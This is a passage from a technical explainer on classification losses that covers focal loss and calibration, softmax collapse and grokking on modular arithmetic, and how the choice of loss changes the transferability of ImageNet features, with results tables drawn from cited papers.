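| Film reviews, Tree-LSTM | 7.4% → 2.6% | 16.1% → 1.8% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

Focal loss gave the lower ECE in ten of the eleven pairs before temperature scaling and in eight after it, though several of the differences after scaling were tiny. It had the lower error in five pairs and the higher error in six, including all four CIFAR-10 networks. On the film reviews, focal loss made the network badly underconfident, with a best temperature of 0.5.

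In the CIFAR-10 runs, the last layer's weights were also larger at first under focal loss than under cross-entropy, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250. Mukhoti and colleagues explain this with the gradient factor, which is above 1 for unconfident predictions and below 1 for confident ones. This explains the reversal better than its timing, because their measurements suggest that focal loss already gave smaller gradients by epoch 100, when its weights were still larger.

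### The entropy bound

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect less confidence. The entropy of a prediction, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how evenly it spreads probability over the classes, and is zero at certainty. For $\gamma \geq 1$, Bernoulli's inequality says that $(1-p)^{\gamma} \geq 1 - \gamma p$. Multiplying both sides by $-\log p$, which is never negative, gives

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p \;\geq\; -\log p - \gamma\,(-p\log p) \;\geq\; -\log p - \gamma H$$

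The second step holds because $-p\log p$ is one of the terms in $H$ and none of the others is negative. Focal loss is therefore at least as large as cross-entropy minus $\gamma$ times the entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that minimising focal loss lowers cross-entropy while encouraging more spread-out predictions.

The bound is weaker support than it looks, because its two sides can have different minimisers. With two classes and $\gamma = 1$, cross-entropy minus entropy is lowest when the correct class has probability $p \approx 0.78$, whereas focal loss is lowest at $p = 1$. A real entropy penalty would therefore give the logits a finite target, as label smoothing does, but focal loss does not.

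Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, start from the same bound and argue that focal loss reduces curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. They conjecture that lower curvature helps improve calibration. Results from Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, give some reason to doubt this. They tracked small networks on CIFAR-10 and found that curvature and calibration error on the training data rose and fell together. But an optimiser designed to find flatter solutions kept curvature lower than ordinary gradient descent did, while calibration was about the same throughout training. They also prove that the average of $e^{-m}$ limits both quantities, where $m$ is the smallest margin in a small neighbourhood of each input. Curvature and calibration may therefore move together only because both depend on margins.

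### Slower growth without an end

On separable data, focal loss has no finite minimum. For a linear classifier with two classes and a large margin $u$, both $1 - p$ and $-\log p$ are close to $e^{-u}$, so the loss is close to

$$\big(e^{-u}\big)^{\gamma} \times e^{-u} = e^{-(1+\gamma)u}$$

The tail is still exponential, but steeper, so the maximum-margin theorem still applies and the weights approach the same direction as under cross-entropy.

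What changes is the speed. The slope of the loss is about $(1+\gamma)e^{-(1+\gamma)u}$ in size, and solving $du/dt = (1+\gamma)e^{-(1+\gamma)u}$ gives

$$u \approx \frac{\log t + 2\log(1+\gamma)}{1+\gamma}$$

The four support vectors used earlier to illustrate the theorem show the difference. With the same step size and starting point, each step now adds $g(p,\gamma)/(1+e^{u})$ to the margin:

| Loss | Margin after 1,000 steps | Margin after 1,000,000 steps | Final probability of correct class |
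|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.9 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| Focal, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.1 | 7.6 | 0.9995 |
| Focal, $\gamma = 3$ | 2.3 | 4.1 | 0.984 |

Late in training, each additional unit of margin takes 2.7 times as many steps as the one before under cross-entropy, and about 55 times as many under focal loss with $\gamma = 3$. In a training run of ordinary length, the margin under focal loss may therefore almost stop growing. However, the final confidence still depends on the length of training and the step size, whereas label smoothing specifies the target directly.

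### Rewarding the wrong probabilities

If the same input can have different labels, focal loss has a finite minimum, but usually not at the true probabilities. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives the example of 100 identical training inputs, 80 of them positive. Cross-entropy is lowest at a prediction of 0.8, while focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at a little over 0.62.

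The gradient factor explains the gap. At a prediction of 0.8 under cross-entropy, 80 positives each pull the logit up with strength 0.2 and 20 negatives each pull it down with strength 0.8. Both totals are 16, so the prediction doesn't change. Focal loss multiplies the positives' pull by 0.11 and the negatives' pull by 1.16. The totals become 1.8 up and 18.5 down, and the prediction falls until they balance.

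Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any $\gamma$ above zero. It is still consistent, so the best possible predictor under focal loss also has the lowest possible error rate. That predictor is underconfident whenever its top probability is between 0.5 and 1, though with many classes and a low top probability it can be overconfident instead. They also found how to recover the true probabilities. If $q_k$ is the ideal predictor's output for class $k$, then

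$$\text{true probability of class } k \;\propto\; \frac{q_k}{g(q_k, \gamma)}$$

The correction divides by the same factor that weakened the gradient, and it never changes which class comes first.

This also affects how to interpret a linear experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, in which focal loss produced much smaller weights than cross-entropy but the same decision boundary. They had flipped 10% of the labels, so the data were not separable and the weights could not grow forever under either loss. If 90% of a group of identical points have one label, the confidence that minimizes the loss is 0.90 under cross-entropy and about 0.77 under focal loss with $\gamma = 1$. The weights were therefore probably smaller more because focal loss has a different optimum than because they grew more slowly towards the same one.

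### Why calibration can improve all the same

Focal loss, like label smoothing, rewards underconfidence, which can offset overconfidence on new data. Komisarenko and Kull formalize this by splitting focal loss into a proper loss and a fixed map that raises confidence. Training with focal loss is equivalent to applying the map to the softmax output and training the result with the proper loss. At test time, practitioners use the softmax output without the map, which is less confident than the mapped version.

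With two classes, the map lies between two temperature scalings, one with temperature $1/(1+\gamma)$ and the other slightly milder. So the network's logits are roughly those of a conventionally trained network divided by $1 + \gamma$. Margins on separable data grow more slowly by the same factor, so the slower growth and the underconfidence are largely the same effect. In the four-point example, the map turns the $\gamma = 3$ margin of 4.1 into about 15.3, not far from the 13.8 that cross-entropy reached.

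Komisarenko and Kull estimate that networks trained on cross-entropy need a temperature of about 2 to 2.5 on new data, while the map for common values of $\gamma$ resembles a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5. These temperatures multiply to about 1, which would explain why networks trained with focal loss often need little further scaling. The two effects cancel only because their typical sizes happen to match, so a dataset with less overfitting should need a smaller $\gamma$.

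Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that pattern on CIFAR-10. The best-calibrated ResNet with 8 layers used plain cross-entropy, the best with 20 layers used $\gamma = 1$, and the best with 110 layers used $\gamma = 2$. When they trained on only a tenth of the images, the best value for 110 layers rose to 3. Focal loss did not help on the larger SVHN dataset, and cross-entropy gave better calibration on most of 30 other datasets. With label smoothing, which already restrains confidence, raising $\gamma$ made calibration steadily worse.

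Brier loss, the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the label, also weakens the pull on confident examples, but it is strictly proper, so it doesn't reward the wrong probabilities. With two classes, its tail decays like $e^{-2u}$, as fast as that of focal loss with $\gamma = 1$. In the comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, the four CIFAR-100 networks had ECEs of 15% to 21% with cross-entropy, 4% to 8% with Brier loss and 2% to 9% with focal loss at $\gamma = 3$. A proper loss with a weaker pull on confident examples therefore seems to give much of the improvement, although Brier loss lowered accuracy more on some networks.

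Nor is all of the benefit a matter of scale. Komisarenko and Kull trained 50-layer ResNets with five random seeds and gave each the best temperature for the measure in question:

| Dataset | Test cross-entropy, trained on cross-entropy | Test cross-entropy, trained on focal loss ($\gamma = 3$) | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2.21 | 2.04 | 5.6% | 2.2% |
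| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

On two of the three datasets, the networks trained on focal loss had lower cross-entropy on new images than the networks trained on cross-entropy. This is further evidence that cross-entropy training optimizes cross-entropy on its training set rather than cross-entropy in general. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on focal loss had higher cross-entropy on new images, and their accuracy was also lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.0%.

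### Adaptive versions and results from 2025 and 2026

Since the best $\gamma$ depends on how overconfident a network would otherwise be, several later losses adjust it during training. Mukhoti and colleagues themselves proposed using $\gamma = 5$ when the correct class's probability is below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes AdaFocal, a 2022 method by Ghosh and colleagues that raises or lowers $\gamma$ for groups of examples depending on whether the network is overconfident or underconfident on validation data. Calibration on the validation data therefore directly affects the gradient. Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce AdaFocal's published calibration scores, even after corresponding with its developers.

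Focal loss has had mixed results in recent comparisons. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025), it gave worse calibration than the uncorrected baseline on one of two versions of CIFAR-100, and its effect varied a lot with architecture. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) found that it left a 110-layer ResNet underconfident on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 6.5%. On SVHN, accuracy with focal loss averaged 66% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points. Those figures would fit three runs that learned normally and two that did no better than guessing. A weak pull on confident examples doesn't obviously explain such failures, because the gradient factor is above 1 when the model is guessing.

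Their own loss keeps the focal factor, adds an "unknown" class, and penalizes the network for giving a wrong class more probability than "unknown". It also blends each label with the network's earlier predictions. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it lowered ECE to 2.9% and raised accuracy from 76.6% to 77.4%. On SVHN, it trained reliably, but squared error on the probabilities gave better calibration at about the same accuracy.

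Morosini and colleagues use a training objective called CalMO to act directly on the margins. They report that it improves test calibration without reducing accuracy. It helped most with Muon, a recent optimiser that evens out the sizes of the gradient's components. With plain cross-entropy, Muon produced unusually large training margins and a training ECE near zero, but the network was still severely overconfident on test images.

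## Networks that raise confidence instead of learning to generalise

Scaling up all the logits by the same factor doesn't change which class scores highest, so cross-entropy can make a network overconfident without making it less accurate. On some small arithmetic tasks, however, networks keep raising their confidence in answers they have memorised and learn the underlying rule very late or never.

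The usual task is addition modulo a prime number, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 is 17 hours past a full turn. There are 113², or 12,769, pairs of numbers to add. Researchers might train a network on 40% of them, about 5,100 pairs, and test it on the rest. Memorising the training pairs doesn't help on the test pairs, where a random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

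Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that networks sometimes went from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after they had fitted the training set. They called this grokking, and it took more training to appear when the training set was smaller. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer had learned to do modular addition by turning it into rotation about a circle. This mechanism developed gradually in the weights, even though test accuracy rose suddenly.

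On small training sets, grokking usually requires weight decay, and without it the network memorises the training data and never generalises. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that growing logits cause both the delay before generalisation and the failure to generalise.

### From larger logits to a gradient of zero

Prieto and colleagues trained one-layer transformers and networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. They used cross-entropy on the whole training set at every step, mostly without weight decay.

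Their explanation starts from how easily the network can memorise the training pairs. The network receives each number as a list of 113 digits, all but one of them zero. When they replaced these lists with random 14-digit binary codes, which made the pairs harder to memorise, training and test accuracy rose together with no delay.

Once the network gets every training pair right, it can lower the loss just by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, usually by making its weights larger. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation. They measured the cosine of the angle between the updates and the scaling direction. In the output layers, the cosine rose to 0.9, so scaling accounted for about 81% of the update's squared length.

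Computers store numbers with limited precision, and eventually the logits grow too large for the softmax calculation. The common float32 format keeps 24 significant binary digits. The next number it can store after 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$, so adding anything smaller than half that gap ($2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006) leaves 1 unchanged.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the example of logits (9, −9, −9), with the first class correct. Standard code first subtracts the largest logit, which gives (0, −18, −18) and exponentials of 1 and two of $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$. Their sum should be 1.0000000305, but float32 rounds it to 1:

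| | Exact value | Standard float32 code |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Gradient for the correct logit | $-3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Gradient for each wrong logit | $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The wrong logits keep their gradients because float32 can store tiny numbers accurately as long as it doesn't have to add them to 1. Prieto and colleagues call the disappearance of the correct logit's gradient softmax collapse, and argue that it stops the network from learning to generalise. Once it happens, the updates follow a computed gradient that differs from the true gradient of cross-entropy.

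Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the exact threshold. With $c$ as the correct class, collapse begins when

$$z_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j} > 24 \log 2 \approx 16.6$$

Prieto and colleagues used $2^{-23}$ as the cut-off, which gives a threshold of about 15.9. If all 112 wrong classes in modular addition have equal logits, the correct logit has to exceed them by about 21.4. The threshold is 5.5 in the lower-precision format bfloat16 and 36.7 in float64. With the logarithmic growth of the earlier four-point example, gradient descent would need about 17 million steps to reach the threshold of 16.6. With Adam, one of Barron and colleagues' networks reached it after about 1,250 steps.

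### Changing the precision, the softmax and the update

If rounding stops learning, more precise arithmetic should postpone the halt. Prieto and colleagues tested this by changing only the number format of the softmax calculation. When the training set was large enough for some generalisation without weight decay, test accuracy rose until collapse began, then stopped improving. Collapse came earliest in float16 and latest in float64, so test accuracy had longer to rise in float64. This is good evidence that rounding causes the halt, because the loss function is the same in all three formats. But when trained on 40% of the pairs, even the float64 network made no progress on the test set.

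In another test, they took a network that was already generalising and removed the correct class's gradient from epoch 6,000 onwards. Learning stopped here too. However, they did this by multiplying the correct logits by zero, which would also change the gradients for the wrong classes, so the test doesn't exactly imitate collapse.

They also replaced softmax with StableMax, which uses a function that grows much more slowly than the exponential:

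$$s(z) = \begin{cases} z + 1 & \text{if } z \geq 0 \\ 1/(1 - z) & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}, \qquad p_k = \frac{s(z_k)}{\sum_j s(z_j)}$$

For the logits (9, −9, −9), the values of $s$ are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.98. For logits of the form $(a, -a, -a)$, $a$ would have to reach about 5,800 before float32 rounded the sum in the same way.

With StableMax and no weight decay, the network with two hidden layers grokked on three standard tasks. One was modular addition trained on 40% of the pairs, where its accuracy had stayed at chance with softmax. The network's weights grew substantially as it generalised, so grokking doesn't require shrinking weights.

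Besides its effect on rounding, StableMax makes the loss fall like a power of the logits instead of exponentially, so gradients shrink much more slowly. As in linear classifiers, training can therefore reach a different solution even in exact arithmetic.

The third intervention acts on the scaling itself. An optimiser called ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad") removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along the current weights $\theta$:

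$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta \cdot g}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−0.5, −1). The part of the gradient along the weights is (−0.66, −0.88), which leaves (0.16, −0.12). A step against the full gradient would therefore mostly scale the weights up. A small enough step against the remaining part alone still lowers the loss, but it changes the direction of the weights and barely changes their length.

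A transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 with the ⊥Grad version of gradient descent reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On modular addition, ⊥Grad generalised sooner than weight decay at its best setting, and training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time.

This result is stronger evidence about surplus pressure than overconfidence is, because ordinary training delayed or prevented a gain in test accuracy. With the same data and loss function, the networks learned the rule early once the optimiser discarded the part of the gradient that mostly raised confidence.

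Scaling up the logits slows all learning under plain gradient descent, even without rounding error. When the margin in a two-class problem grows from 5 to 15, the logit gradients shrink by a factor of about 22,000, including any part of them that would have improved the features. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Lyu and others that grokking with cross-entropy and no weight decay would take gradient descent about $10^{100}$ steps.

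Prieto and colleagues explain the usual delay in generalisation under weight decay in a similar way. Weight decay pulls the weights back along the scaling direction. At first, larger logits lower the cross-entropy by more than they raise the penalty, so scaling continues. Once these two effects balance, the remaining updates mostly change the network's answers.

### The October 2026 fix

Barron and colleagues corrected the rounding without changing the loss function. Their code keeps the wrong classes' exponentials in a separate sum, $S = \sum_{j \neq c} e^{z_j - z_c}$, and calculates

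$$L = \log(1 + S), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = -\frac{S}{1 + S}$$

A standard library function computes $\log(1+S)$ accurately without first rounding $1+S$. In the gradient, the denominator may still round to 1, but the small number remains in the numerator. For the logits (9, −9, −9), this gives the correct gradient of $-3.05 \times 10^{-8}$.

This isolates the arithmetic better than StableMax does. Barron and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 31 with AdamW and strong weight decay, using the standard code and their own. These are the average test accuracies over three to five runs:

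| Number format for the loss | Standard cross-entropy | Fixed cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| float32 | 94.3% | 100.0% |
| float64 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

StableMax reached 97.3% in float32. The gains in the two lower-precision formats are only about one standard deviation of the standard runs, so the table alone is modest evidence. But the networks with the fix also grokked sooner in all five float32 runs. They still generalised only after a delay, so rounding can lengthen the delay but isn't its original cause.

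The difference was larger without weight decay. On the task $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97, test accuracy rose to 61% for both networks. Then the standard network reached the rounding threshold and its accuracy fell to 23%, while the fixed network kept improving to 85%. The fixed network's logits kept growing, so larger logits don't always prevent generalisation, at least with Adam.

Barron and colleagues also worked out where the logits stop growing under AdamW with weight decay. While gradients are much larger than Adam's small stability constant $\epsilon$, the steps stay about the same size. Once gradients are smaller than $\epsilon$, the steps shrink and weight decay can balance them. Because the gradients shrink like $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the left-hand side of the threshold formula, this happens at about

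$$m = \log(1/\epsilon)$$

For the default $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the formula gives 18.4, and the networks settled at 17.9. Both values are just above the float32 threshold of 16.6, so with default settings, standard cross-entropy runs into the rounding problem before weight decay stops the growth. With $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, the limit would be 16.1, and the network would settle before reaching the threshold.

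Maaz found that the first published code for the fix produced invalid gradients when every logit except the largest was effectively minus infinity, a condition that also occurs routinely inside transformers that hide later words from earlier ones. Barron and colleagues corrected the code and reported that their experiments had used an internal version without the error.

### Rounding as a source of sudden progress

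Liu and colleagues argue that softmax collapse does not merely stop learning. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits sum to zero, so a step that lowers the wrong logits also raises the correct one. But in the float32 example, the gradients sum to $3.05 \times 10^{-8}$. Each step then shifts the average of the final layer's weight vectors, which shifts the features, and the two changes reinforce each other.

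Eventually some examples fall back below the rounding threshold and their missing gradients return. Because recent gradients have been tiny, Adam is by then dividing by a very small number, so it takes a step about 50 times larger than the previous one. The loss jumps to roughly the level of random guessing. Researchers had seen such spikes since 2022 and called them slingshots. Liu and colleagues eliminated them by computing only the loss in float64. In a separate fix, they eliminated the spikes by forcing the gradients to sum to zero.

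On division modulo 97, each spike raised test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. In this case the rounding error helped the network generalise, apparently by moving it out of a state in which it was learning very little.

Barron and colleagues argue that the effect of a spike depends on what else controls the weights. If the network rescales its features before the final layer and has no weight decay, a spike enlarges the earlier weights, so later steps are relatively smaller, as if the learning rate had been lowered. With neither rescaling nor weight decay, a spike can destroy what the network has learned, as in the fall from 61% to 23%. The same rounding error can therefore stall, help or harm generalisation, so it is a poor guide to what cross-entropy itself rewards.

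### Scaling, weight size or slow features

An older explanation attributes the delay to the size of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) observed that training loss is typically low whenever the weights are large enough, while test loss is low only when they are in a middle range. A network that memorises with large weights would therefore generalise when weight decay had shrunk them into that range.

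Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn this into a formula. They claim that the delay is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log \frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay, and the two norms are the sizes of the weights after memorising and after generalising. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001 and the squared norm falls by a factor of 7.4, the expression gives 2,000 steps. Across 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a related task, the delay varied with weight decay and learning rate much as predicted. The formula covers only training with weight decay, so it can't be a general explanation. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, in networks whose weights kept growing, much as Prieto and colleagues saw with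 StableMax.

Scaling is hard to separate from weight size because in many networks the logits grow when the weights do. ⊥Grad prevents both, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) treats its success as evidence for the importance of weight size. In a more direct test of the logits, Prieto and colleagues found that penalising their size, with no weight decay, also led to grokking. But a network can make its logits smaller by shrinking its weights, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two either.

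Generalisation can also be delayed without cross-entropy. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a simple model trained on squared error, which has a finite target and so doesn't reward endless scaling. One input feature identifies the class perfectly but is very weak, and several hundred others are pure noise (360 in one experiment with 400 training examples). The model quickly uses the noise to fit the training labels, but learns the useful feature on a time scale inversely proportional to its strength. Test accuracy therefore rises late, even without weight decay.

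Several causes can each delay generalisation, so grokking is not always a symptom of cross-entropy. But in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained, scaling took up most of the gradient after memorisation, and removing the scaling largely removed the delay.

### Larger networks and natural data

If scaling held back ordinary networks in the same way, the two remedies should improve them too. Prieto and colleagues tried both on an 18-layer ResNet for images and on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The figure for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is how often the right token was among the model's top five guesses.

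| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

Only ⊥Grad on CIFAR-100 gave a clear improvement, and StableMax made performance on both of the larger tasks considerably worse. These baselines already used weight decay, which limits scaling, and the language model was trained for only one pass through its data, which left it little chance to memorise. The results suggest that scaling reduces accuracy only slightly in normal training, although they don't rule out a larger effect in long training runs on small datasets.

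Softmax collapse occurs in language models. Liu and colleagues trained a GPT model with 110 million weights on web text and found that about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Many were highly predictable, such as the words in "example.org". They argue that visible slingshots are unlikely when only some of the examples in a batch collapse, because the others still supply gradients. They saw none in an image network trained in batches of 256, although about half of its examples had collapsed after a million steps. Computing the GPT model's loss at higher precision did not limit the growth of its logits. After 100,000 steps the average logit was 183 with float32 and 498 with float64. They attribute this growth to the uneven frequency of words, which pushes the features and the output weights in a common direction.

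## How the choice of loss changes features and their transfer

In the arithmetic experiments, cross-entropy's rewards beyond accuracy could determine whether a network learned the rule. On natural images, well-tuned losses usually give similar accuracy, but the networks trained with them can compute very different features, which matters for reusing a network on another task.

In transfer, a practitioner trains a network on a large dataset, removes the final layer, and uses the penultimate-layer features to classify images from a smaller dataset. In linear transfer, the practitioner freezes the network and trains only a new linear classifier on its features. In fine-tuning, the practitioner continues training every layer.

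### Nine losses on ImageNet

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet with each of nine losses. They chose each loss's settings and stopping time by accuracy on held-out ImageNet images. They then measured linear transfer to eight other datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and photo collections of food, birds, scenes, cars, pets and flowers.

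They also measured class separation, meaning how tightly the features of one class cluster compared with the spread of all features. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. If $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class, and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ the average distance between any two images (with every class counting equally), then

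$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

If images of the same class are 0.30 apart on average and images in general are 0.46 apart, $R^2$ is 0.35. If the distance within classes fell to 0.07 and the overall distance stayed the same, $R^2$ would be 0.85. At $R^2 = 1$, the features of all images in a class point in exactly the same direction. For feature vectors scaled to length 1, $R^2$ is also the share of the variance that lies between classes.

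The table lists the losses in order of class separation. The last two columns give linear transfer accuracy.

| Loss | Difference from plain cross-entropy | ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | – | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | Softens the labels | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 92.5% |
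| Dropout | Randomly switches off penultimate features | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 92.6% |
| Logit normalisation | Fixes the length of the logit vector | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 92.0% |
| Extra weight penalty | Penalises large final-layer weights more | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 92.4% |
| Logit penalty | Penalises large logits | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | Fixes the lengths of the features and class weights | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.1% |
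| Squared error | Gives every logit a fixed target | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% |

ImageNet accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the nine losses, while transfer accuracy on cars varied by 45 points. Every alternative except squared error gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy than plain cross-entropy. Yet plain cross-entropy had the best or tied for the best linear transfer on every dataset except pets.

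Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average linear transfer was −0.93. The relationship isn't exact; for example, logit normalisation separated the classes less than the extra weight penalty did but transferred worse to cars. The pattern also held for Inception v3, a network without skip connections. On a large set of chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, plain cross-entropy features were significantly better than all the others for four of five conditions and tied for best on the fifth.

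The car dataset shows why tight clusters can hurt transfer. Its 196 classes are specific car models, none of which is an ImageNet class. A network trained on ImageNet has to distinguish sports cars from convertibles, but not one sports car from another. Telling car models apart therefore depends on variation within ImageNet classes. By the measure above, this variation accounts for about 65% of the variance in the features under plain cross-entropy, but only about 15% under squared error.

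### Only the late layers differ

Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer with a measure called centred kernel alignment. For a shared set of images, it calculates how similar each pair's features are within each network, then compares the two networks' sets of similarities. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the features doesn't change the result, so the measure can compare networks that started from different random weights.

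Most layers were very similar whichever loss the network was trained with, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network. The number of non-zero features also differed consistently only in those later layers. In the penultimate layer, 92.8% of features were non-zero under plain cross-entropy, but fewer than 25% were under logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error.

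This helps explain why the choice of loss mattered so little after full fine-tuning. On cars, networks pretrained with plain cross-entropy reached 91.3% and those pretrained with squared error 91.4%, although they had been 45 points apart with frozen features. Averaged over the eight datasets, fine-tuned accuracy was 86.2% for plain cross-entropy and 86.4% for the best alternatives, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Cosine softmax and logit normalisation were about a point lower, mainly because they did worse on scenes.

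Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, so it can replace the part of the network that differed. The similarity of the earlier layers also suggests that the squared-error networks learned details such as the shape of a headlight, but that their last few layers probably discarded them.

### Changing only the temperature

The nine losses differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show that class separation itself causes poor transfer. Kornblith and colleagues therefore varied only the temperature $\tau$ in cosine softmax. In this loss, the logit for a class is the cosine of the angle between the features and that class's weight vector, divided by $\tau$, plus a constant for the class. Unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, $\tau$ applies during training and so affects what the network learns.

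A cosine can't exceed 1, so a network can't raise its confidence by making the features or weights longer. With 1,000 classes, equal wrong logits and no constants added to the logits, the correct logit has to exceed the others by 9.1 to give the correct class a probability of 0.9. At a temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, this takes a difference of only 0.09 between the cosines, but at $\tau = 0.08$ it takes 0.73. If the wrong weight vectors are all at right angles to the features, the features can be up to 85° from the correct weight vector at $\tau = 0.01$, but only 43° at $\tau = 0.08$. A higher temperature therefore forces the features of a class to point in more nearly the same direction.

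| Temperature $\tau$ | ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ | Cars | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 57.2% | 93.6% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 56.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 50.3% | 82.2% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 35.5% | 63.2% |

The lowest temperature gave the worst ImageNet accuracy but the best transfer on seven of the eight datasets, with pets again the exception. Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed the same while transfer to cars fell by 19 points. Someone who tuned the temperature on ImageNet accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer either setting, although the two produce very different features.

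This is much stronger evidence than the correlation across losses that class separation matters. At $\tau = 0.02$, cosine softmax also matches plain cross-entropy in ImageNet accuracy, nearly matches it in $R^2$, and comes within two points of it on cars. But less separation isn't always better. At $\tau = 0.01$, $R^2$ is lower than under plain cross-entropy, and the features transfer better only on cars and birds and slightly worse on the other six datasets.

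Plain cross-entropy separated the classes least, even though it never stops rewarding more confidence. A plausible explanation is that the network can become more confident by making the logits larger, without forming tight clusters. Most of the alternatives limit that option by restraining the logits or the weights. The growth in scale that makes a network overconfident may therefore also have preserved some of the variation within classes. If so, this growth makes the predicted probabilities less accurate but helps linear transfer.

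### When tighter clusters help

Tighter clusters are useful when the new task has the same classes as the old one. Kornblith and colleagues replaced the final layers of their ImageNet networks with new ones trained on 40,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. The order then reversed, with plain cross-entropy producing the worst features and losses with greater class separation producing much better ones. They describe features with high separation as overfitted to the pretraining classes, rather than to the individual training images.

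The pets result fits this explanation. Of the dataset's 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Translating an ImageNet network's answers into pet breeds gives 71.2% accuracy, compared with 4.0% for the same procedure on cars.

The alternative losses were also slightly better on most versions of ImageNet that keep the classes but change the images. On sketches, accuracy was 21.8% with plain cross-entropy and 24.8% with cosine softmax. So the loss that generalises best to new images of familiar classes may not be the one that generalises best to new classes.

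Stronger data augmentation, however, raised the ImageNet accuracy of plain cross-entropy from 77.0% to 77.7% while leaving class separation almost unchanged, at $R^2 = 0.353$. Augmentation also added to the gains from the other losses, whereas combining two of the alternative losses or penalties usually gave no further gain. So the alternative losses probably all improve accuracy in much the same way, and augmentation in a different way.

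Kornblith and colleagues cite conflicting studies of learning from only a few examples per class: in one, increasing class separation improved accuracy, and in another, reducing it did. They suggest that the trade-off might be smaller for networks pretrained on much larger datasets with many more classes, because those classes are more likely to overlap with the new task's. Their experiments covered only moderately large networks and datasets.

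### Neural collapse

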